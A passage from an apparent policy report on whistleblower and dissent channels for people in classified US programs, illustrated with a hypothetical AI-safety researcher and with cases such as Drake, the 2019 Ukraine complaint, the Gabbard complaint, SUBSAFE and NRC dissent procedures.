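The researcher has some safeguards against a complaint being ignored. The inspector general must tell the researcher about any action on the complaint within three days of taking it. The researcher may also tell a committee member or staffer that the complaint exists and when it was filed, so the committee can ask what happened to it.

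The inspector general may not reveal the researcher's name without consent, unless the investigation makes disclosure unavoidable or a Justice Department official needs the name to decide on a prosecution. DeVine points out that this rule binds only the inspector general, not a journalist or member of Congress who learns the name. In a compartment with a dozen members, colleagues might guess the name anyway.

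The Director of National Intelligence can also stop the intelligence community's inspector general from investigating, if the director decides that vital national security interests require it. The director must explain the decision to the committees within seven days, so they at least learn that an investigation existed.

### Who decides whether it was a reprisal

If the agency then moves the researcher to a worse job, its inspector general can investigate and recommend a remedy. The agency head must "carefully consider" the recommendation but can reject it. The researcher can then ask the inspector general for the whole intelligence community to convene and lead a panel of three inspectors general, but that official can decline. The panel has 180 days to finish its review, and the agency head can reject its recommendation too. The intelligence committees receive an annual report on these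 recommendations and the agencies' responses, so an agency head who rejects one may face political consequences.

The law bars courts from reviewing how an agency handled an urgent concern, and it gives employees no right to sue over a retaliatory loss of clearance. An agency can defend its action by showing that it would probably have done the same thing without the disclosure. In an ordinary civil service case, it would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard.

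Even without the 2014 law's limits, the researcher would have trouble challenging the loss of a clearance in court because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, who worked at a submarine repair base, because of his criminal record and past drinking, and removed him from his job, which required one. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board hearing civil servants' appeals could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether it had been right to deny the clearance. The majority regarded a clearance decision as a prediction about someone's future behavior that outsiders are poorly placed to second-guess.

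Egan had not reported any wrongdoing, but courts have applied the ruling to people who say they lost their clearances for doing so. A federal appeals court has since left room for some discrimination claims, but only narrowly, where a colleague knowingly gave security officials false information. The Supreme Court also said in Egan's case that its usual deference applied unless Congress "specifically has provided otherwise". Congress could therefore have let courts enforce its 2014 ban on clearance reprisals, but it chose not to.

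None of these laws protects an employee who gives classified information to a reporter. The Espionage Act has no exception for disclosures in the public interest, so an employee who has tried every official channel and failed still risks prison by going to the press. The employee also cannot show classified evidence to a lawyer unless the government has approved the lawyer to see it.

### Different badges, different rights

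Four people working on the same secret AI model could have quite different rights, depending on who employs them.

Civil servants outside the intelligence agencies have some of the strongest protections. The Office of Special Counsel, a separate federal agency, can investigate reprisals against them. They can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board and then to a federal court, although *Egan* limits challenges to clearance decisions. They may give classified evidence to an inspector general or the special counsel. They may give it to Congress if an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it does not reveal intelligence sources or methods. They may tell the press about wrongdoing if the information is unclassified and no statute forbids its release.

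These rights may become harder to use. Wagner (2026), in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*, reported that the Trump administration was considering drastically expanding the use of nondisclosure agreements at federal agencies. A 2012 law already requires such agreements to state that they do not override whistleblower rights, but that clause may not reassure a nervous employee when the same document threatens punishment.

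A separate law covers members of the armed forces. Nobody may restrict them from communicating lawfully with a member of Congress or an inspector general, and they can also report through their chain of command. The law forbids superiors to retaliate by threatening them, withholding a promotion or opening an investigation. But it contains no procedure for handling classified information in a complaint, and the 1998 act does not mention military members. A sailor assigned to an intelligence agency is therefore protected from reprisal but has a less clear route for reporting classified evidence.

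Employees of defense contractors who are punished for reporting wrongdoing can complain to the Pentagon's inspector general. If the Pentagon denies them a remedy or takes too long to decide, they can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. A similar law covers contractors of civilian agencies. Both laws exclude disclosures about the activities of intelligence agencies, so a contractor's engineer working on a secret missile may have a right to a jury trial that an engineer working on a secret intelligence system lacks.

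Intelligence contractors could use the 1998 route to Congress from the start, but no statute specifically protected them from losing their jobs or clearances until 2018. They now have roughly the same protection as intelligence employees, and depend on executive branch officials to enforce it in largely the same way.

### The contractor bill that had not become law

For much of 2026, Congress considered the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, a bill to strengthen contractors' rights. The Senate passed its version, S. 4631, on May 21 (Congressional Record, 2026). The bill would make clear that no federal official has the authority to ask a contractor to punish a whistleblower, and it would let an agency propose discipline for an official who made such a request. This might cover requests like DOE's message to Bechtel about Tamosaitis. The bill would also protect former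 employees who made disclosures before they left, and stop companies from making staff waive these rights.

The Senate version would repeal the exceptions for intelligence work and list intelligence agencies among the organizations covered, which could allow many intelligence contractors to go to court. The U.S. House of Representatives passed its version of the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026) in July with the exceptions still in place. FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* noted that the House bill did not cover intelligence contractors.

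The House took up the Senate's bill on November 30. Representative Grothman, who led the debate for it, said the housing department's inspector general had found that weak protections discouraged contractors from coming forward, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *The Senate Clears Epstein II Without a Vote* (2026) reported that the House passed the bill two days later with an amendment, so it went back to the Senate instead of becoming law. If the two chambers do not agree on a text before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in the next one.

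Even the Senate's version would leave large gaps for a secret AI program. Courts still could not review the loss of a clearance, and agencies would handle urgent concerns as they do now. Someone who refused an order would be protected only if obeying it would break a law or rule related to a contract. A contractor's researcher who declined to help deploy a risky model would therefore need to identify a law or rule against deploying it to be protected.

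Contractors also came under new pressure that November, when President Trump issued Executive Order 14438. It requires them to notify the White House about requests from Congress concerning their work for the executive branch, according to Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (2026). They must also withhold communications that the White House considers privileged, according to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). A company that disobeys could lose its contracts and future government work. The order cannot repeal the statutes that protect employees who approach Congress, but it gives companies a strong reason to discourage their staff from talking to a committee.

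### Would a forecast of danger count?

Now suppose nobody has lied to Congress. The model passed every required test, but the researcher's own experiments suggest it will behave dangerously once the agency runs thousands of copies with little supervision. The program's chief scientist disagrees and approves the deployment.

The researcher could argue that the flaw is a "serious or flagrant problem" in an intelligence activity, but the definition of an urgent concern excludes "a difference of opinion concerning public policy matters". How the model will behave is a technical question, but whether to accept the risk looks more like policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections In Brief* (2018) describes a wider exclusion from the reprisal protections, which covers disagreements over policy, strategy and analysis unless there is a reasonable concern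 about legality. DeVine adds disagreements with management. An agency could describe most safety disputes in those terms, including Roger Boisjoly's objection to launching Challenger in the cold.

The program also has to be an intelligence activity. A model that helps analysts read intercepted messages would probably qualify, but one that designs weapons for the Department of Energy might not.

The researcher might do better by reporting a substantial and specific danger to public safety, which could be a protected disclosure even if it is not an urgent concern. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court considered similar wording in civil service law and looked at how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A warning about a small chance of catastrophe at some unknown date would be strong on seriousness but weak on likelihood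 and timing.

An inspector general would then have 14 days to judge a claim on which the program's own scientists disagree. Inspectors general mostly employ auditors, investigators and lawyers, so the office might have to ask the experts who had already rejected the warning. If the inspector general rejected it too, the researcher might still be able to go to Congress. DeVine reads the 1998 act as giving employees a way to inform the committees even when officials decide that a complaint is not an urgent concern. But the researcher would have to do this without knowing whether the law protected it.

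A forecast of how a model will behave would probably not qualify as an urgent concern on its own. The researcher would have a much stronger case if managers had also skipped a mandatory test or hidden a result from Congress, because an inspector general can establish either fact without predicting the model's behavior. Similarly, an engineer could have reported Marshall's apparent failure to pass on the 1985 launch constraint without proving that the O-rings would fail. Staff in an AI program with few written safety rules would have fewer violations to report.

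### Why the government keeps the channels closed

The government's main argument is that a leak cannot be undone. Once a newspaper prints a secret, foreign governments can read it, even if the employee who leaked it was mistaken. An employee in one compartment may also be unable to judge the harm, because a detail that looks trivial there could expose a source or a weakness in another program. Officials with a wider view can judge the harm better.

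Presidents also claim a constitutional power to control classified information, including what Congress receives. In 1998 the Justice Department argued that Congress could not let employees give it classified information without their superiors' approval. Congress replied in the findings of the 1998 act that it had a "need to know" about wrongdoing in the executive branch. The resulting procedure lets employees report to Congress but leaves agency heads some control over how they do so.

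A trusted internal channel may also prevent leaks. DeVine argues that employees who expect confidentiality and fair treatment are more likely to follow the rules, while those who distrust the process may stay silent or disclose secrets improperly. This is a good reason to have an official channel and to enforce the ban on reprisals, since employees have little cause to trust a process whose findings their own agency can reject.

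These arguments justify keeping secrets from the press much better than they justify keeping reprisal cases out of court. Judges already handle classified evidence in criminal trials under a 1980 law, and they routinely decide whether an employer punished someone for making a complaint. The government can reply that it can drop criminal charges to protect a secret, whereas an employee who sued could force it to choose between revealing the secret and losing the case. That is a real problem, but Congress could reduce it by letting a judge examine the evidence in private and rule only on why the agency acted.

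## What happened to complaints made through intelligence channels

Few complaints about secret programs become public, and those that do usually involve a scandal or a powerful official. Three are documented well enough to follow closely: one in 2002 about a wasteful surveillance program, one in 2019 about a president's phone call, and one in 2025 about the Director of National Intelligence. These cases probably make the system look worse than it is, but they show how it handles a complaint that threatens someone important.

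### Trailblazer and the raids

Around 2000, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, needed a better way to search growing internet traffic. A small team inside the agency had built a prototype called ThinThread, but the NSA's leaders chose Trailblazer, a much larger program that contractors would build. William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, NSA veterans who had retired in 2001, complained to the Pentagon's inspector general in September 2002 that the agency was wasting money on Trailblazer. Diane Roark, who had overseen the NSA as a staff member of the House Intelligence Committee, joined the complaint. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA executive, did not sign it but gave evidence to the inspector general's auditors.

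The inspector general took more than two years to review the complaint and largely agreed with them. In a classified audit of December 2004, the office concluded that the NSA was spending inefficiently on a system that could not fully exploit the digital intelligence available. Many employees asked the auditors not to name them because they feared reprisal. The NSA gave up on Trailblazer in 2006, after spending more than $1 billion by most press estimates. The audit may have contributed to that decision, but by then Congress also knew that the program was late and over budget.

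In December 2005 the New York Times revealed that the NSA had been monitoring some Americans' communications without warrants, and the FBI began looking for the newspaper's sources. In July 2007 agents searched the homes of the four people who had signed the Trailblazer complaint. They searched Drake's home that November. The government never charged the other four.

Drake had also begun corresponding in 2006 with Siobhan Gorman, a Baltimore Sun reporter who wrote about Trailblazer's failures, though he said he gave her only unclassified information. A grand jury indicted him in April 2010 on ten counts that carried up to 35 years in prison. Prosecutors accused him of keeping five classified documents, obstructing justice and lying to the FBI, but did not charge him with leaking.

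The evidence about the documents was weak. The NSA had posted one, marked unclassified, on its internal network, and it declassified another within months of the indictment. J. William Leonard, a former head of ISOO, the office that monitors classification, said the second document should never have been secret. He filed a formal complaint about it, which a later head of ISOO rejected.

Judge Richard Bennett then ruled that some of the unclassified substitutes prosecutors wanted to show the jury would not give Drake a fair trial. The government withdrew evidence rather than reveal it. In June 2011, days before the trial, prosecutors dropped all ten charges in return for Drake's guilty plea to a misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a government computer. Bennett sentenced him to a year of probation and 240 hours of community service, and called the government's delays "unconscionable".

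The Trailblazer complaint reached the right office, and the auditors upheld much of it, but the NSA kept the program going for more than a year afterwards. Drake lost his career and went to work in an Apple store. His prosecution followed his contact with a reporter, so it does not prove that the government punished him for helping the auditors. But the Pentagon inspector general's office had promised Drake confidentiality, and John Crane, a former senior official there, has alleged that colleagues helped investigators find him by revealing his role to the Justice Department. Crane has also alleged that they destroyed records that could have helped Drake's defense.

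### Was the official route open to Snowden?

Edward Snowden has cited Drake's treatment as a reason for bypassing official channels. In 2013 Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, gave journalists many classified documents. Some showed that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls.

The House Intelligence Committee argued in 2016 that Snowden could have gone to an inspector general or to Congress, and that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. The NSA said it had found only one relevant email, in which he asked its lawyers how executive orders ranked against statutes. Snowden says he also raised his concerns in person with colleagues and supervisors.

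Edward Snowden could lawfully have reported the phone records program to an inspector general. He would have had a serious argument, since a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorize the program. But he lacked the specific protections that intelligence contractors gained in 2018, and his complaint would also have gone to congressional committees that already knew about the program, which judges on a secret surveillance court had approved. These obstacles help explain why he went to the press about phone records, but they do much less to justify disclosing documents about foreign intelligence operations. The government charged him under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia since 2013.

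### The 2019 complaint about Ukraine

On August 12, 2019, an intelligence employee filed an urgent concern about President Trump's July 25 phone call with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The complaint alleged that Trump had pressed Zelensky to investigate Joe Biden, a likely rival in the next election, and that White House officials had moved the record of the call to a computer system for especially sensitive secrets. The employee had not heard the call and relied on what other officials said.

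Michael Atkinson, the Trump-appointed inspector general for the intelligence community, decided within the 14-day limit that the complaint was urgent and appeared credible. Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, then had until September 2 to send it to Congress. He consulted the White House and the Justice Department instead. On September 3, the department's lawyers issued an opinion that a president's call with a foreign leader was not an "intelligence activity" under the director's authority, and that Maguire therefore did not have to forward the complaint.

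Atkinson disagreed. On September 9 he told the House Intelligence Committee that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. The committee subpoenaed it, and press reports soon connected it to Ukraine. On September 25 the White House released its record of the call and let the committees see the complaint. This was 44 days after the employee had filed it and 23 days after the deadline.

The employee's account of the call closely matched the White House record, in which Trump asked Zelensky for a "favor". The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. The administration had released military aid to Ukraine on September 11, two days after Atkinson's letter. By then Congress was pressing for the money and three House committees had opened an inquiry, so it is hard to tell how much the complaint contributed to the release.

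This complaint had by far the largest effect of the three, but it reached Congress only because Atkinson told the committee about it and the case became a public scandal. If he had accepted the Justice Department's opinion, the committee might not have known what to ask for. Nearly 70 inspectors general later signed a letter objecting to that opinion, and in 2022 Congress gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as urgent.

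Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020 and said he had done a terrible job. Trump also attacked Mark Zaid, one of the employee's lawyers, and in 2025 the administration revoked Zaid's security clearance. That December the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ordered the government to restore the clearance, and the judge called the revocation "retribution", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance* (2025). Petrillo, Vandergriff and Moore's case summary, *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), records that the government appealed in January 2026.

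### Reopening the case in 2026

In March 2026 the House Intelligence Committee voted to release transcripts of Atkinson's 2019 testimony, according to its *Chairman Crawford Releases Transcripts from 2019 Hearings with Former ICIG Michael Atkinson* (2026). In April Tulsi Gabbard, by then the Director of National Intelligence, released documents from his inquiry and accused him of helping to manufacture a conspiracy. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set out its case in *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used By Congress To Impeach President Trump* (2026).

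ODNI mainly criticized Atkinson for interviewing only four people, relying on secondhand evidence and never asking for the record of the call. These are weak objections to a preliminary finding. The law did not require firsthand knowledge, and he had only two weeks for the review. In August 2019 he had explained why he was not requesting the record in that time. He found only that the complaint deserved a closer look, and the record of the call soon supported that finding.

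ODNI's criticism of the complainant was stronger. The complainant had spoken to Democratic staff of the House Intelligence Committee before filing and had not told Atkinson's investigators. The Washington Examiner's *Whistleblower contacted Democrats before filing Trump complaint that led to first impeachment* (2026) reports that the complaint form did not disclose this contact either. The omission had no bearing on what Trump said to Zelensky, but it was a good reason to examine the complainant's motives, and it gave critics an easy way to attack the complaint years later.

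Gabbard's office also sent the Justice Department a criminal referral concerning one or more former intelligence employees, according to the Washington Examiner's *ODNI files criminal referrals for ex-inspector general and whistleblower* (2026). The referral sought investigations of both the complaint and the inspector general's handling of it, Cohen, Perez and Lyngaas reported for CNN. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the referral apparent retaliation in *Warner Statement on Gabbard's Criminal Referral of Lawful Whistleblower* (2026). Even if prosecutors never bring charges, an employee deciding whether to complain now has to consider how a future director might treat the complaint seven years later.

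### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

In 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint about Gabbard herself. It alleged that, for political purposes, someone had restricted a highly classified report and an intelligence agency's legal office had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. The report concerned an NSA intercept of two foreigners discussing a person close to Trump, according to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*. The employee's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, said Gabbard had taken a paper copy to the White House chief of staff and told the NSA to send the details only to her. Analysts could not tell whether the foreigners were gossiping or deliberately spreading false information.

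The employee's lawyers published a chronology in Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026). Together with press accounts of a letter from the inspector general, it gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-April 2025 | The employee files a one-page complaint without compartmented details |
| May 21 | The employee completes the complaint with the classified evidence |
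| June 4 | Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, finds it urgent if true but cannot judge its credibility |
| June 6 | The employee asks to go to Congress and requests security guidance from Gabbard |
| June 9 | Johnson finds the first allegation not credible and still cannot assess the second |
| December 4 | Christopher Fox, the new inspector general, raises the missing guidance with Gabbard |
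| January 30, 2026 | Gabbard approves sending the complaint to Congress |
| February 3 | Eight congressional leaders get access to it |

Published accounts disagree about the length of the delay partly because they count from different dates. The leaders saw the complaint almost eight months after the request for guidance and about eight and a half months after the employee completed the filing. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes gave the delay as "over nine months" in a letter (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), but they counted from May, which makes that figure too high. The delay was about nine and a half months counting from the first contact in April.

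Gabbard's press secretary said there had been no delay, but that the classified details had made the review much harder (Klepper, 2026, *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*). Fox, however, gave Congress several reasons for a delay. He said Gabbard told him in December that her former acting general counsel had never informed her that the guidance was outstanding (quoted in Washington Examiner, 2026, *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for 'political purposes'*). He also cited the complicated classification, the government shutdown that began in October, and his own arrival as inspector general that month. The shutdown and the change of inspector general cannot explain why nobody provided guidance between June and September. His office had asked for it at least monthly (Bertrand, 2026, *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of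 classified intelligence*).

Warner accused Gabbard of missing the 21-day deadline. The Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint* reports her reply that the deadline applies only when an inspector general finds a complaint both urgent and credible. She was right, but the law sets no deadline for the security guidance the employee still needed before going to the committees, and in this case the guidance had to come from Gabbard, the subject of the complaint.

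Gabbard also blamed the employee for putting sensitive intelligence in the complaint. The lawyers say the original page contained no compartmented information and that the inspector general's investigators asked for the rest. An AI researcher could face the same dilemma, because a complaint may be too vague to seem credible without the test data, but including the data may make it too secret to deliver.

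### What the eight leaders could see

The complaint went to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. They could read a heavily redacted copy but not keep it or take notes. When they asked for the underlying intelligence report, ODNI said it could not provide an unredacted version because of executive privilege, which normally protects a president's discussions with advisers. Warner and Himes called this use of the privilege unprecedented for an intelligence report and asked who had asserted it.

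The Republican chairs of both committees rejected the complaint within days, making it unlikely to proceed, according to *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took* (Klepper, 2026). Senator Tom Cotton, one of the chairs, suggested that it came from political opponents. Warner said he could not judge it with so much redacted.

The first allegation looks weak. Fox pointed out that the employee had no way to know why the report was restricted, and that agencies have many legitimate reasons to restrict one. But nobody had found the second allegation false. Johnson could not assess it, and her office closed the matter in June 2025 without further investigation. This left the eight leaders with an unresolved allegation and little evidence to resolve it.

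Fox was Gabbard's senior adviser before he became inspector general, according to his official biography in ODNI's *Inspector General*. Gabbard also placed another adviser, Dennis Kirk, in the inspector general's office in May 2025, while the employee was still completing the complaint. Greenblatt, in *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter*, called such appointments deeply problematic. He is not neutral, since Trump fired him as an inspector general, but an employee could reasonably share his worry. In Fox's favor, he sent Congress a complaint that he would not have judged urgent himself, because he thought he had to respect his predecessor's decision.

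The employee still had no guidance on meeting the committees when Warner and Himes wrote to Gabbard on February 24. ODNI's general counsel had argued that showing the complaint to the eight leaders was enough. The employee's lawyers replied that the law also entitles their client to present the information in person, and threatened to sue. They also said their client had learned of Johnson's June 9 finding only from Fox's letter in February, despite the rule that complainants be informed within three days.

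Gabbard left office in June 2026, according to *Tulsi Gabbard Makes a Major Move On Her Last Day As DNI* (Bolt, 2026). By then, the complaint had reached a few members of Congress but had not produced a full investigation. The employee has stayed anonymous, so the public cannot tell what harm the complaint has done them.

### How reprisal claims fare

People who say an agency punished them for reporting a problem seldom win. Kevin Poulsen reported in the Daily Beast in 2018 that the intelligence community inspector general's office had examined 190 reprisal cases at six agencies in an unpublished review. The agencies had found in the employee's favor only once, and that case took 742 days.

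The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) lists six reprisal investigations completed between October 2025 and March 2026. The office partly upheld one claim, from an ODNI employee who alleged unpaid work and two denied promotions, and found the other five unsubstantiated. Two of those five came from CIA employees who said the agency had punished them for disclosures that included urgent concerns. Four of the six case numbers begin with 23. If this means those four cases opened in 2023, each took at least 21 months.

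These figures don't show how many employees suffered reprisal. Some claims are mistaken, and an agency can often attribute a poor performance review to something other than reprisal. But the delays would discourage even someone with strong evidence. At the end of March, the inspector general's office was also evaluating 28 requests for an outside panel to review an agency's decision. It had closed three in six months. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take more than four and a half years. The office had moved the program to its lawyers in February to speed it up.

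The office also received seven new urgent concerns in those six months and sent none to Congress. It found that three did not qualify and that two came from people who were ineligible to use the procedure. One complainant withdrew, and one case remained open. In one of the three cases that did not qualify, more evidence arrived after the 14-day review had ended. The complaint had already been rejected as an urgent concern by then, though the office kept the option of investigating further under its other powers.

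The inspector general also reported trouble getting evidence. The law entitles the office to direct access to information across the intelligence agencies, but the office has no technical access to most records outside ODNI. Its investigators often have to request files from the part of an agency they are investigating, which is sometimes led by a subject of the inquiry. In a secret AI program, the managers whose decisions were under investigation might control the test logs.

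### Firing the watchdogs

Inspectors general can act on a complaint only while they hold office. Trump fired about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's Robert Storch, whose office handled many complaints from the military and its contractors. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that by June 2026 he had fired nearly 20 and his administration had held up funding for the council that coordinates the work of inspectors general.

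The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the January firings had broken this law. But she did not reinstate the eight who had sued, partly because Trump could have given the notice and fired them again.

Atkinson lost his job after sending Congress a complaint about the president, who had the power to fire him. Presidents have some reason to want inspectors general they trust, and Ronald Reagan dismissed all those he inherited in 1981, though he rehired several. But Atkinson's successors know what happened to him, and that may make them more cautious about complaints that would anger the White House, even if nobody threatens them.

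The offices are also losing staff, doing less oversight and taking longer to get their reports to the public, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished*. The 43-day shutdown in late 2025 probably caused some of that delay.

### Complaints that work quietly

The intelligence inspector general's hotline opened 318 complaints between October 2025 and March 2026, and most of the people who made them will never be in the news. Before the president's State of the Union address in February, one tip led inspectors to examine the ODNI office responsible for keeping the organization running in an emergency. They made nine recommendations about its readiness and working conditions. ODNI's chief operating officer agreed with all nine and had fixed several problems before the speech.

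That tip arrived in time and changed something, which is what a safety researcher would want. It helped that managers could correct the problems without cancelling a major program or admitting to misconduct. A researcher who finds a flaw that the AI program's managers can repair in a few weeks may also succeed. If the finding threatened the whole program or the official in charge of it, the outcome would be closer to the Trailblazer and Gabbard cases.

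## Government systems that let staff object or stop work

Complaint channels for intelligence staff work best when somebody has broken a rule. But many safety disputes involve no wrongdoing, only a manager who has looked at the evidence and honestly judged the risk acceptable. Several US agencies have built procedures for these disputes, including some used in secret military programs. The Navy's submarine safety program has one of the best records, and it doesn't depend on a worried employee winning an argument.

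### Submarines that need a certificate to dive

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators never established the exact cause, according to a Navy account published by SpaceRef. The leading theory is that a pipe joint burst and the reactor shut down. In that theory, the crew then couldn't force enough water out of the ballast tanks to surface.

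The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound and found 14% substandard, Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003. At that rate, more than 400 of the joints would have been substandard. But the Navy had wanted the tests done only if they didn't delay the ship, and nobody tested the rest.

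The Navy created SUBSAFE within two months of the Thresher's loss. Its aim is "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull will keep water out and that critical systems will work, according to *Lessons from the Loss of the USS Thresher (SSN 593)* (2022). The program covers only what affects flooding or recovery from it, so it excludes systems such as the weapons.

A submarine must have SUBSAFE certification before it can submerge, according to the memorial group Thresher Base. Certification covers design, materials, assembly and testing. For each of these, the shipyard must produce "objective quality evidence", meaning a measurement or record that somebody else can check, not just an experienced welder's word. The records can trace a metal back to its quarry, and the Navy keeps them for the submarine's life, according to the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA).

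Under SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, three offices share the power to approve a submarine. A program manager controls the cost and schedule, independent engineers decide which designs and repairs are technically acceptable, and a safety office checks the evidence. The manager can choose among the options the engineers accept but can't overrule them. The builder has to prove that the submarine is safe, and a missing record can keep it in port. This reverses the burden of proof at Thiokol, where engineers had to prove that Challenger was unsafe.

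Auditors examine each submarine before its sea trials. They also visit shipyards to see whether staff follow the rules. If workers open a certified pipe, they must document the job and restore the certification.

The Navy lost 16 submarines in non-combat accidents from the First World War to 1963, by NAVSEA's count. It has lost one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Scorpion was built before SUBSAFE began and had not yet received the new design changes, according to The Day's *Every day, we work to make sure that it does not happen* (2013).

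That comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the 16 were primitive early boats. Between the Second World War and SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines at sea, or about one every six years. At half that rate, to allow for a smaller fleet, it would have expected to lose about five more by now. The chance of losing no certified submarine would be about 1 in 200 (e^−5.25 ≈ 0.005), so luck is a poor explanation for the absence of losses. But one of the three sank after a fire and another after a collision, and SUBSAFE does little to prevent either, so better training and equipment probably explain some of the improvement.

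The program also does not cover every hazard. In 2005 USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain, and one sailor died. A Navy officer told The Day that SUBSAFE had been critical to getting the damaged submarine home, but certification had not prevented the collision.

Written records can also be false. From 1985 to 2017, Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. A colleague training to replace her noticed suspicious results, which exposed the fraud. Her records had looked complete, as did those of the Army officers who certified training that never happened.

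### Naval Reactors and the flight deck

Naval Reactors is a separate office responsible for the nuclear reactors on the Navy's ships, from their design to their disposal. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran it for more than 30 years. When he left in 1982, an executive order set the director's term at eight years and guaranteed direct access to the secretaries of energy and the Navy. Congress later wrote both provisions into law. Most officers change jobs every few years, but with an eight-year term, a director who approves a shortcut may still be in charge when it causes trouble. The office also keeps its own representatives at shipyards and laboratories, so bad news can reach headquarters without going through local managers.

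The Columbia Accident Investigation Board admired how Naval Reactors handled dissent. The office's leaders encouraged minority opinions, and if nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers had to examine it critically themselves. The Navy reports no reactor accident in more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation. Outsiders can't fully check how the office achieved this record, because much of its work is classified. Discipline in the nuclear force has also failed at times. In 2014 the Navy moved to expel at least 34 sailors from it over a cheating ring that had lasted at least seven years.

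Aircraft carriers give far more power to junior staff. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who observed carriers at sea in the 1980s, reported that even the most junior person on deck had a duty to suspend flight operations if they saw a danger. Officers might review the decision later, but they did not punish anyone for being wrong. In a story often told about the carrier Carl Vinson, a sailor reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders sent airborne planes to bases on land while the crew searched, and honored the sailor the next day.

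When a false alarm on an aircraft carrier makes a pilot abandon a landing, the pilot usually loses only some fuel and a few minutes, and the crew can quickly see whether the deck is clear. Stopping an AI training run could cost far more, and it might take weeks to find out whether the alarm was justified.

### How a differing professional opinion works

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors, has a slower procedure for technical disputes. It created the differing professional opinion process in 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident. The agency revised the process in March 2026. Under the earlier rules, which the NRC (2023) set out in detail, a dispute went through six steps:

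1. The employee normally raised the issue informally first. If that failed, they filed a form that explained the agency's position, their objection and the likely consequences of ignoring it.
2. A program manager screened the form within 10 business days and could take another 10 to seek an informal settlement.
3. The agency appointed a panel, normally of three people, including one from a list the employee could supply. The chair could not be the employee's supervisor or that supervisor's boss.
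4. The panel and the employee agreed on a written summary of the issues. The panel then had 75 business days to investigate and report.
5. A senior official, usually the head of the office that had issued the disputed document, made a decision within 30 business days. This official did not have to follow the panel's advice.
6. The employee had 15 business days to appeal to the NRC's executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if the office reported to them.

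The fifth step was the weak point, because even if a panel from outside the chain of command agreed with the employee, the official whose office was being criticized could reject its findings. The appeal partly made up for this, but contractors could not use it.

An appealed case could take more than ten months even if everyone met the targets. Managers were expected to act promptly on immediate dangers, but filing an objection did not automatically suspend the disputed decision. NASA, by contrast, usually suspends a decision while someone contests it, according to *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 comparison of dissent procedures by the nonprofit Project On Government Oversight (POGO).

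An employee who wanted to stay anonymous could ask a manager to file the objection and relay messages to and from the panel. The NRC did not accept an objection if nobody knew who had raised it. The form could include classified information if the employee marked and protected it properly. A secret program could therefore use a similar procedure if the panelists had the right clearances.

In 2006 the NRC added a simpler procedure, called non-concurrence, for objections to documents still in draft. Between 2010 and 2018 staff used it almost 15 times a year, while they filed differing professional opinions a little over three times a year. Objecting to a draft is probably easier because the agency has not yet committed to a position.

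### A panel at Energy, a reply at State

DOE created its own differing professional opinion process in 2005, partly in response to the Columbia accident. It covers only technical concerns about the environment, safety and health. Employees of DOE's contractors, who far outnumber the department's own, can file objections and appeal to headquarters.

DOE's panels can be less independent than the NRC's. A panel needs to include only one department employee and can sometimes consist of a single person, and a senior manager who works for the contractor may make the first decision. But the decision-maker must get a senior DOE official's approval before departing from the panel's recommendations, a useful check that the NRC's 2023 rules lacked.

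The State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from 1971, guarantees much less. A diplomat can send a message directly to the secretary of state's policy planning staff and usually gets a reply within 60 days, but nobody has to investigate or settle the objection. Officials originally required the messages to be top secret because they wanted to hear dissent but keep it inside the department.

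| Procedure | What staff can contest | Who decides | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|
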